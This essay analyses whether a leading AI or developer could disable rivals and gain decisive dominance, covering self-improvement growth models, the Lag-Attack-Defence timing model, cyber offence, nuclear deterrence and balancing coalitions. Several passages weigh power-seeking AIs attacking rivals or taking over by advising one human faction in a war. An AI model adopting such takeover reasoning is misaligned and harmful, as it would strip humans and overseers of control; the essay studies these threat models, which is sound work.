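The model gives both developers the same k, though the leader may well have more to spend. If the leader's AI doubles in capability every four months and the follower's every five, the leader gains an extra factor of two over 20 months, even with p equal to 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe how success could produce such a difference. Better AI brings in revenue, which buys chips and data for the next model. They consider this effect self-evident for single companies, but note that laboratories currently get most of their budgets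 from investors, who can finance a promising follower as easily as a leader.

### How many doublings fit into the lead

When growth is exponential, the ratio depends only on the lag L and the doubling time D:

ratio = 2^(L/D)

A lead is therefore large only if the doubling time is much shorter than the lag. A developer three months ahead needs a doubling time of about 27 days to be ten times as capable as its follower, and about nine days to be a thousand times as capable. Even if growth is accelerating (p above 1), the leader gains little during the lag unless its capability doubles several times in that period.

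Today's AI models generate a few thousand tokens a second at most, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. A leader with a three-month head start would barely finish one generation before its rival reached the leader's starting point. More computing power would help, but chips, power supplies and data centres take months or years to build. In 2008 it was easier to imagine an AI that thought at the speed of a computer chip and rewrote itself within hours, so that it might improve many times before anyone else noticed.

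Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, quantifies how the development cycle limits the growth of a lead. He defines a reproduction number R, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It compares how much an improvement in AI boosts later research with how much harder it makes further progress. If R is above 1, an advantage grows with each generation of AI. But the advantage multiplies by R at most once per cycle, however fast the research becomes. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the advantage can double at most once every six months.

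This is a good argument against the original version of foom, but it assumes that improvement requires a new training run. Developers can also change the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions, in a few days. If future models learned on the job, as Sutton wants, they might not need retraining at all. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, mainly conclude that AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year, but wouldn't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. They report that this still held when their model used part of the progress to shorten training runs.

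### Estimates of the feedback

Davidson and Houlden extend earlier work at Forethought by Davidson and Daniel Eth. They imagine a company whose AI does all of its AI research while its stock of chips stays constant. In their equations, extra AI labour raises the pace of research by some power a, and good ideas become harder to find at a rate b. This amounts to

p = 1 + a − b

They report their estimates as r = a/b, so p is above 1 exactly when r is. Their median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate once AI had taken over the research.

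An r of 1.2 implies only slight acceleration. If, for illustration, a is 0.3, then b is 0.25 and p is 1.05, and each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the previous one. A leader with a three-month head start and an initial doubling time of four months would begin about 1.7 times as capable as its follower. After nearly three years, the leader would have improved a thousandfold but would still be only about twice as capable as the follower. At the top of the range, with r at 3.6, the ratio between their capabilities would grow much faster.

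The acceleration would also eventually end. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits, and in their model the returns worsen as it approaches them. A leader near the limits would slow down while the follower still grew quickly, so a lead that had widened would shrink again. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

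Cunningham and colleagues start from present conditions, in which people still do much of the research. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities. The first is how fast algorithms improve relative to research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1. The second, which they call almost unknown, is how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch index. The third is how many points better algorithms add, which they estimate at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency. The product exceeds 1 if one extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent:

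1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1

To see whether AI had reached this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came with the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is roughly 4. That makes the feedback about 60 per cent as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires, so p is below 1. They think even this estimate is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

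The two estimates are compatible because they describe different stages. Doubling software efficiency doubles research labour in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, but not in today's laboratories, where human researchers still do part of the work. So p could be below 1 now and rise above it later. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of each point to increase, and cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the nine co-authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

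METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because a single jump in speed may come from a larger k, with p still below 1. Burtsev argues more generally that fast progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin too slowly for anyone to notice. To detect it, researchers would have to measure whether each improvement in AI contributed more to the next than the previous one had. To know whether Anthropic was pulling away from its rivals, they would also need the rivals' figures, and no rival has published a comparable assessment.

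AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that process, the total would only halve, so the developer's efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as in speeding up existing code, and less in designing a new kind of model. A developer that automated the easy part first would lead only until its rivals automated the same part.

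### Who has the chips

Research on AI requires experiments, and experiments need computing power. If a laboratory suddenly had a million excellent AI researchers but no extra chips, many of them might sit idle. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this the best objection to rapid progress through software alone, and examines it with a standard formula from economics:

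Y = [½Kᵖ′ + ½Lᵖ′]^(1/ρ), with p′ = ρ

How much extra research labour can speed up software progress depends on ρ, a measure of how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If ρ is negative and computing power stays at its present level, software progress cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its present speed, however much labour is added. Estimates from American manufacturing put ρ at about −0.4, which would limit progress to about six times its present speed. At −0.2, the limit would be 32 times.

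Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. The manufacturing estimates come from modest changes in the number of workers, whereas the number of AI researchers could grow many thousandfold, and those researchers would also become smarter and faster. More efficient algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. One objection is that the experiments that matter may be the large ones, close in size to the biggest training runs. Forethought answers that such experiments have become rarer over the past decade, relative to the world's supply of chips, without slowing the improvement of algorithms. It still puts the chance of a software explosion despite the bottleneck at only 10 to 40 per cent. An explosion here means a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training computation within a year on the same hardware.

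Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) are less optimistic in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Using data on a leading laboratory, they find that accounting for the computing bottleneck lowers the estimated returns to research about threefold, to below 1. They propose testing this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets, which nobody has yet done on a large scale.

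A bottleneck in computing power makes a runaway lead through clever software less likely, but it could make a lead in hardware more durable. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements in algorithms pay off mainly in very large models. In an extreme version of this, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. Suppose two companies both have algorithms of quality 100. One has 100 units of computing power and reaches a capability of 10,000. The other has 10 units and reaches only 100. The second company knows everything the first one knows, yet it is a hundred times less capable. Copying ideas would then help large rivals far more than small ones. The same formula also limits the leader, whose better algorithms do nothing for it until it has the chips to use them.

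### What leaks, and what that does to a lead

Burtsev extends his model to several laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose one unit of improvement at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 units in its own next generation and 0.4 units in its rival's. Alone, each laboratory's improvements would fade, because 0.7 is below 1. With both laboratories, each unit produces 1.1 units in total, so improvements across the pair grow by 10 per cent per generation. If only one laboratory starts with an advantage of 1 unit, the two have 0.7 and 0.4 after one generation, 0.65 and 0.56 after two, and 0.68 and 0.65 after three. Total progress accelerates, while the lead shrinks from 1 unit to about 0.03.

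So Yudkowsky could be right about self-amplifying progress and Hanson right about who benefits from it. In Burtsev's simulation of three closed laboratories, their capabilities gradually diverge. In his open network, where no laboratory could sustain self-amplifying progress alone, AI moves from roughly human level to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years in the closed case. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't measure how much real laboratories learn from each other.

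Leaks can also hold a lead at a steady size. If the leader's own research would widen the ratio by 10 per cent a month, and copying closes a fifth of the gap each month on a logarithmic scale, the ratio settles at about 1.6. If secrecy halves the rate of copying, the ratio settles at about 2.6. A leader that guards its methods can therefore increase its lead without improving its research.

Copying is attractive partly because failed experiments are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. A rival that knows which idea worked can skip many of the attempts that didn't. It may learn this from a paper or from a researcher who changes jobs. Former employees of OpenAI, for example, founded Anthropic, another leading laboratory, in 2021.

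Distillation is a more direct way to copy, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the output of its R1 model to improve several smaller models. Distillation works only if the follower has access to the stronger model, and it usually brings the follower closer to the leader but not past it. A leader can slow distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding its model's reasoning, and can prevent it almost entirely by not releasing the model.

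AI labs have become more secretive since the transformer paper. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are a more recent example. If secrecy keeps increasing, the fast copying of earlier years will be a poor guide to the future.

### Leads so far

Among publicly released models, leads have lasted months rather than years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and rivals needed about a year to match it. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar results. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Laboratories released their strongest models fairly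 quickly during the period that average covers. The estimate also relies on benchmarks, where a distilled model can look better than it does in unfamiliar work.

The Epoch index rises by 14 or 15 points a year, so one point represents a little under four weeks of progress. Opus 4.8's one-point lead over Opus 4.7 is therefore small. A three-month lead is about three and a half points. If each point adds 9 per cent to researchers' effective effort, that lead would give the leader's researchers roughly a third more effective effort than those of a rival with the same staff and chips. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is still too weak to widen the lead by itself.

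Comparisons of public models leave out models that developers haven't released, such as the version of Claude that Alpöge used. Suppose one company releases each model a month after finishing it and another waits six months. If their newest public models are equally good, the second company is five months ahead. While it waits, it can use the better model for its own research, and nobody outside the company can distil it.

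A company that releases quickly may appear to lead a more cautious rival that has a better unreleased model. The gap between companies' best internal models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones, but it is likely to be larger when the leader has the most reason to withhold its best model, because the model is either dangerous or more valuable for research than as a product.

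### When a modest lead is enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in a 2019 essay that a developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough to dominate all rivals together, even if AI improved gradually and those rivals kept advancing too. He reasoned that the effect of a lead depends on how much progress happens in that time. A country whose weapons were 30 years ahead of everyone else's would have had an enormous advantage in most twentieth-century wars. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage. The leader could also keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's.

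Davidson and Houlden estimate that handing research over to AI would initially make software progress about eight times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range from 2 to 32. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a three-month lead makes the leader's algorithms about 1.3 times as efficient as a rival's. At eight times that pace, the same lead equals two years of progress at the old rate, making them 3 × 3 = 9 times as efficient. This requires no further acceleration, so p need not be above 1. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that in a rapid acceleration, small differences in technical skill could produce large differences in power.

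Kokotajlo's argument depends on the lag staying the same length while everything else speeds up. A follower would also have AI researchers, and they could reproduce a published result or analyse a rival's product much faster than people can. If copying became eight times as fast, the three-month lag would shrink to about 11 days and the advantage would go back to 1.3. Some delays would be harder to shorten. A follower waiting for a shipment of chips would still have to wait just as long, and one that can't see the leader's methods or use its model may have nothing to copy.

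## Could the leading AI disable its rivals before they catch up?

A follower three months behind can expect to reach the leader's present position in three months, unless the leader stops it. Bostrom considers this possibility in a chapter of *Superintelligence*. If the leader could cripple every rival while it was ahead, it would not matter whether its lead had been growing or shrinking. This ability is the decisive strategic advantage that Kokotajlo thought even a modest lead could bring.

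People who think about AI strategy have long discussed the idea that whoever first creates sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise their opponents easily. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call this the "dominance doctrine" in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the corresponding plan, which is to build the first self-improving AI and hope that it improves fast enough to cripple rivals who may be only slightly behind.

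In the technology races Bostrom looked at, the leader was usually between a few months and a few years ahead. He thinks this could be enough if progress speeds up. Suppose an AI takes a year to get from the human level to strong superintelligence, and the first nine months take it to what he calls the crossover, the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. A project with a six-month head start would then become superintelligent while its nearest rival was still three months short of the crossover.

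In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) noticed a difficulty with the period before the crossover. Most of a project's improvement then comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contributed a longer dissent to the same summary. He argued that new technologies normally spread, because an inventor earns more by selling a technology widely than by hoarding it, and that a small group with a technical edge still does less research than everyone else combined. He calculated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that the team wouldn't have to outproduce the whole economy, since overpowering the armies of the northern hemisphere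 might be enough. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than to let it steal theirs.

His figures depend on the size of the project. A project that spent $100 billion would match his example with a hundredfold gain, and leading developers' budgets have come much closer to that amount since 2014. His point about governments has held up better, because a company that large is hard for them to overlook.

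### Would the leader use its advantage?

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, wanted it to threaten or launch a first strike before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have given an international agency control of uranium mining and nuclear technology. Stalin, expecting the other powers to outvote him, rejected the plan, and an arms race followed.

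It isn't clear that the United States could have dominated the world even if it had tried. One reader of Grace's summary thought it could have, by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

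Bostrom thinks an AI with a decisive lead over its rivals might lack several restraints that human leaders have. People benefit less from each additional unit of wealth or territory, so they avoid large gambles. A state wouldn't risk all its land for a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much. That bet breaks even on average, so an AI that valued every unit equally would take it at slightly better odds. People also follow moral rules, settle for what is good enough, or act as their office requires, whereas an AI might simply maximise whatever it values. And people hesitate because revolutions often turn out differently than intended, but a superintelligence might foresee the result more clearly.

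Human conspirators also have to fear each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power and exclude the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Each member therefore has a reason to respect the existing rules. A single unified AI has no fellow conspirators to fear. The last restraint is the harm an attack would do, which for a nuclear war would have been almost unthinkable. But a state with a big enough technological lead might be able to disarm everyone else without killing anybody, and would find that much more tempting.

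These arguments assume an AI that pursues one set of goals without limit. Training might instead give it modest goals or a dislike of seizing power, though nobody knows how well these would hold with stakes this high. The point about conspirators also assumes that an AI's copies stay loyal to it. If Sutton is right that returning copies could corrupt the original, an AI spread over thousands of data centres might have reason to fear that some of its copies would turn against it.

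### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn Bostrom's question into one about timing. They circulated their model as a draft for comment, and no published version seems to have followed. It has two AIs, each of which seeks power and can improve itself, and four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
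- Lag time (LT) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to prepare a defence.

An attack is any action that permanently disempowers an opponent without a defence. A completed defence always works. If the leader's takeoff starts at time t₀, the two earliest possible dates are

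leader's attack = t₀ + TT + AT

follower's defence = t₀ + LT + TT + DT

The leader wins if its attack comes first. Both dates contain t₀ and TT, so these cancel, leaving

AT < LT + DT

Suppose takeoff lasts 90 days, the follower is 60 days behind the leader, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. The leader can attack on day 96, but the follower's defence would be ready on day 153, 57 days too late. If takeoff lasted only 10 days, the dates would be day 16 and day 73, and the defence would still be 57 days too late.

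Takeoff time cancels out only because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. If the follower's takeoff were 20 days shorter, perhaps because it had copied the leader's methods, the effect would be the same as cutting the lag by 20 days. A developer that slowed its AI down with extra safety measures would lose time in the same way. The result also depends on the assumption that timing alone decides whether an attack works. In Bostrom's example, the shape of the takeoff matters because it leaves the leader much more capable than its rival, but the model doesn't account for that gap in capability.

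Subtracting DT from both sides gives AT − DT < LT. The leader therefore wins if the attack time exceeds the defence time by less than the lag. If attacking is quicker than defending, any lead is enough. The outcome can also change when attack and defence slow down or speed up together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, so the leader just wins, because the difference of 50 is less than the lag. If scarce resources made both attack and defence take 50% longer, the times would be 150 and 75, and the follower would be safe, because the difference of 75 is more than the lag. By the same arithmetic, faster AIs favour the leader if the lag stays the same, which is another form of Kokotajlo's argument about leads.

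Nobody knows the real values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with probabilities. They treat lag, attack and defence as independent and normally distributed, with these means and, in brackets, standard deviations:

| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Average of lag + defence − attack | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 | nearly 1 |
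| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 | about 0.003 |

The leader wins whenever lag plus defence minus attack is above zero. In the slow-attack case, this total averages −12. Because the variances add, its standard deviation is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4, which puts the average 2.75 standard deviations below zero. The total is treated as normally distributed, so the leader wins only about three times in a thousand.

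These probabilities are so extreme because they assume that we know the inputs very precisely. If the averages stay the same but lag and attack time each have a standard deviation of 10, the leader's chance in the slow-attack case rises from 0.3 per cent to about 20 per cent. The standard deviations are guesses in both versions.

A cruder method needs only the order of the three times. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence is longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, an attack of days and a defence that takes half as long as the attack. They give a total probability of 0.92 to the orderings in which the leader is certain to win. That is a minimum, because the leader might also win when the attack takes longest. For example, an attack of 10 days still succeeds against a lag of 7 days and a defence of 5.

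If the leading AI is around three months ahead, as recent leading public models have been, and a defence takes a few days, it must prepare and carry out a disabling attack in a little over three months to succeed.

### What changes when the AIs can choose

The simple model assumes that the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then drop this assumption and have the leader maximise expected utility, as Tarsney's agent does when deciding whether to seize power. If winning is worth 1, leaving the follower alone 0.4 and failing 0, the leader attacks when its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If retaliation or lost trade made failure worth −2, it would need a chance above 80 per cent. They expect winning to be worth much more to an AI than holding back, and failing to be worth somewhat less than holding back. They conclude that unless failure is very bad for the leader,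 leaders will nearly always attack and followers will nearly always prepare a defence.

Letting either AI choose between attack and defence changes little. A follower that attacks while the leader is building its defence starts late, so it succeeds only if AT + LT < DT. The follower also risks having no defence if the leader attacks first.

Uncertainty about who is ahead has a bigger effect. An AI that might be the follower has less chance of winning by attacking and more reason to protect itself, so both AIs become more cautious. Developers may be in this position, since they can see each other's released models but not their unreleased ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest that rivals should know less about each other's capabilities. Political scientists usually recommend the opposite, because states that agree about their relative strength can strike a bargain without fighting.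 The recommendations differ because the model rules out bargains.

More rivals also make the leader's task harder, because it has to satisfy the inequality for every one of them. If it had a 90 per cent chance of disabling each of five rivals, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of disabling them all would be 59 per cent. With ten rivals it would be 35 per cent. But the outcomes would not be independent if all the rivals ran the same software, because one attack might work on all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have different kinds of weaknesses.

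Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein keep the assumption that the AIs can't make a deal, but defend it with an argument from the political scientist James Fearon. Both sides lose something in a war, so two rational opponents should prefer a settlement unless they have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or can't trust each other to honor the settlement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions hold between AIs. A follower that gave something up to avoid an attack would have no assurance that the leader, now stronger, wouldn't attack anyway. AIs that could inspect each other's code or bind themselves to a treaty might avoid this problem, and the leader might also keep its word if it had a lot to gain from trade.

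Their suggestion for bringing relative strength back in is a formula from the economics of conflict. If C₁ and C₂ are the resources that leader and follower put into the fight, the leader's chance of winning could be

p = C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

where m is how strongly the outcome depends on the ratio. A leader 1.7 times as strong, as in the earlier example of a three-month lead, would win 63 per cent of the time if m were 1 and 93 per cent if m were 5. There is no data from which to estimate m for a fight between AIs. The formula does show that the leader's victory need not be all or nothing, and that a lead which grows during takeoff would improve its chances, as Bostrom thought.

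### Attack and defence in computer networks

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that defence takes longer than attack. They have cyber conflict in mind, where the defender needs to find nearly all the flaws because an attacker needs only one that was missed. Most of the research they cite concludes that offence has the advantage when both sides invest little, though some of the researchers are more sceptical.

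In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that the advantage can shift from the attacker to the defender as both sides invest more. As a toy example, suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability q. The attacker can exploit a flaw that it has found and the defender has not, which has a probability of q × (1 − q) for each flaw.

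| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance of at least one opening |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better tools for finding software flaws help the attacker at first, because they increase the number of flaws that only one side knows about. Once both sides can find nearly every flaw, there is little left to exploit. AI that searches code cheaply could take software through this whole progression, and the dangerous period is in the middle, when only one side knows about many of the flaws.

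The table assumes that both sides have equally good tools, but a leader with a better AI would have better tools than its rivals. If the attacker found 99 per cent of the flaws and the defender only 50, an opening would be practically certain. A head start for the defender has the opposite effect. If it had already found 99 per cent when the attacker could find 90, the chance of an opening would be about 9 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend such a head start, with developers using AI to repair their systems in advance. A developer can also give defenders access to a new model before releasing it to everyone. This protects well against criminals who get the model later, but it doesn't protect a rival from a leader that keeps its best model to itself and is planning an attack.

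Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inference from cyber research to the model has a gap. They reason that if offence has the edge, investment shortens attack time faster than defence time, so defence must take longer. But if investment cut attack time from 100 days to 50 and defence time from 20 to 15, attack would have gained more and defence would still be much quicker. On the other hand, the model favours the follower by treating a finished defence as permanent, even though every new version of a program can introduce new flaws.

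A successful break-in is also far from enough to disempower a rival permanently. A laboratory that lost its models to an attack could restore them from an offline copy. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment around 2010, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching.

### Rivals with armies

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that their model fits a conflict between an AI and humanity, which would look more like a conventional war. The same doubt applies to a conflict between two AIs if each has the backing of a state. The leader would have to defeat the rival's state as well, or at least stop it from fighting back.

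A rival's computers alone would be hard to disable. A large state can spread its AI over many data centres, and copies of a model's weights take up little space. Destroying the chips would do more lasting damage than deleting the software, because chips are slow to replace. But attacking data centres in another country is an act of war, and the attacker may depend on the same chip factories as its rival.

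Nuclear weapons make failure far worse for the leader. A state with missile submarines at sea can retaliate after losing its cities, its government and its AI. If the leader had an independent 95 per cent chance of disabling each of ten submarines, at least one would survive 40 per cent of the time, and one submarine carries enough warheads to destroy many cities. Even at 99 per cent, at least one would survive almost 10 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, where winning was worth 1 and holding back 0.4, if failure brought a nuclear reprisal worth −100, the leader would attack only if it were more than 99.4 per cent sure of success. But deterrence depends on the leader having something to lose, and an AI with copies hidden around the world might care much less about a nuclear strike than a government does.

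The usual reply is that a superintelligence could invent a way around deterrence, such as a means of tracking submarines or an effective missile defence. Whether it could do so within its lead depends partly on how much experimenting this takes. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) compares an ordinary and a superintelligent agent in simulated research. On easy problems, the superintelligent agent finished in 12 steps and was only 1.8 times as fast, because there was little to speed up. When three quarters of the possible hypotheses were useless, it still needed 13 steps, and was 7.5 times as fast only because the ordinary agent wasted so much time. If each step were a month of tests at sea, 13 steps would take more than four times as long as a three-month lead. The simulation does not establish how many steps a real weapon would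 need, but it does show that an agent can be much faster than its rival and still take a long time.

The leading AI might also avoid a direct fight. Readers of Grace's summary discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Sceptics pointed out that the Spanish had seized their opponents' leaders, carried diseases the locals had no immunity to, and recruited large numbers of local rebels, who wrongly expected to benefit. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have similar help, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge.

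This is a more plausible route past nuclear deterrence than a surprise attack, since no one would know whom to retaliate against. But it takes longer, and the leader has little time to attack before rivals catch up. Cortés took about two years to conquer the Aztec capital, and he had no rival with comparable weapons three months behind him. Christiano conceded to other readers that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with the completely unprepared world of 2014. He would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked close.

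### Striking the leader first

In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, no one can act before finishing a takeoff. Real states already have spies, hackers and missiles, and could use them while the leader's AI was still in development. If S is the time from the start of the leader's takeoff until a rival state has noticed it and struck, pre-emption succeeds when

S < TT + AT

Takeoff time now matters a great deal. If takeoff lasts 90 days and the attack takes 6, the state has 96 days. With a 10-day takeoff, it has 16.

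*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will sabotage a rival's AI projects before it acquires the means to dominate them, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Since every state can expect this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

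Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. The case for racing to superintelligence assumes that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make the race dangerous, because if both are true, a government that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes.

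A reader of Grace's summary brought up a rough precedent, Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor before it could start operating. But a reactor is a single, easily recognised building. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is running a chatbot or training a superintelligence, and an AI project can move its work to other sites. Sabotage also only delays the leader unless the saboteur keeps it up. The strategy also needs a threshold at which states strike, even though AI capability rises gradually.

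Some states may prefer to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states that weigh the expected gain from racing against the harm from a superintelligence that no one controls, and finds conditions under which it is rational for both to pause. It sets the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. In a much simpler calculation with the same figure, a state with an 85 per cent chance of gaining 1 unit should hold back if it would lose more than 5.7 units in a catastrophe. A government that believed its own engineers had the risk under control would use a lower figure and keep racing.

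The threat of pre-emption also gives the leader a reason to hide its progress and hurry through takeoff, which leaves its rivals with less time and worse information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how officials in such a crisis could miscalculate as they make decisions under time pressure from huge streams of AI-generated data, some of it possibly meant to deceive them. Rivals might then attack a leader that was far from a decisive advantage.

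## Can a balance of power among AIs last?

If the leading AI can't disable its rivals in one stroke, or isn't sure enough of success to try, several AIs will keep growing. The leader could still outgrow all the others combined within a few years. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts the others would let it. He expects them to form a balancing coalition, an alliance of weaker actors against the strongest one, as people do in strategy games such as *Civilization*.

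### A coalition against the leader

In these games, land supports cities, cities produce science and soldiers, and soldiers conquer more land. Someone playing against the computer usually becomes unstoppable before the game ends. In games between people, every player knows that a lead will keep growing, so the others ally against whoever becomes too strong or aggressive. In Millidge's experience, the shifting alliances settle into two, occasionally three, blocs of almost equal strength. He thinks AIs that came out of a close race would do the same, since the first AI could beat any one rival but not several at once.

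For example, suppose a leader holds 30 per cent of all resources and seven rivals hold 10 per cent each. Assume that strength is proportional to resources and that allies' strengths add up. The leader is then three times as strong as any single rival but weaker than any four of them together. If everyone grows at the same rate, these ratios stay the same, however high the rate is.

Now let the leader's resources triple every year while each rival's double. The leader's annual growth factor is 1.5 times theirs, and it draws level with their combined total after t years, where

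30 × 1.5ᵗ = 70, so t = ln(70/30) / ln(1.5) ≈ 2.1

| Year | Leader | Each rival | All seven rivals | Rivals needed to outweigh the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 70 | 4 |
| 1 | 90 | 20 | 140 | 5 |
| 2 | 270 | 40 | 280 | 7 |
| 3 | 810 | 80 | 560 | More than there are |

How long this takes depends on the ratio between the growth factors. A leader that grows by 15 per cent a year while its rivals grow by 10 per cent is also growing "1.5 times as fast" in the everyday sense, but it would need about 19 years to pass them.

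The coalition is also harder to hold together than it looks from the totals. In the first year, four rivals are enough, so each of the seven can hope that the others will do the work. After two years the coalition needs all seven, and the leader can break it by buying off one, which would give the leader's side 310 units against 240.

The assumption that strengths add up may fail too. Allies who coordinate poorly lose some of their strength, though at the start the seven could lose more than half of theirs and still be stronger than the leader. Timing may matter more than this inefficiency. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of battle in which each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. A force's fighting strength is then the square of its size, so the leader's is 30² = 900. Four rivals fighting together have 40² = 1,600 and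 win. But if the leader fights the rivals one at a time, each has a strength of only 100, so the leader can beat all seven and have √(900 − 700), or about 14, units left. An alliance that reacts slowly could therefore lose to an opponent with less than half its resources.

Balances of power have sometimes held and sometimes failed. Coalitions of European powers defeated revolutionary and Napoleonic France, although it took them more than twenty years. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC, after their alliances against it had repeatedly broken up. Millidge points out that historical rulers communicated slowly and often cared about things other than relative power. AIs could exchange messages instantly, which would make a joint defence easier to organise.

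After the Cold War, the United States had no equal, and many political scientists expected other states to balance against it. *Unrest Assured* (2011) recounts that Kenneth Waltz and other realists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power among states, predicted that new great powers would soon restore the balance. No grand alliance against the United States formed in the 1990s, and scholars still disagree about whether its dominance has ended. *The End of the American Era*, a reply to Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, accepts that the United States remains the most powerful country but argues that the world is no longer unipolar. The gap has narrowed mostly because China grew. If restoring a balance among AIs took decades, it would come far too late in the example above, where the rivals have two years.

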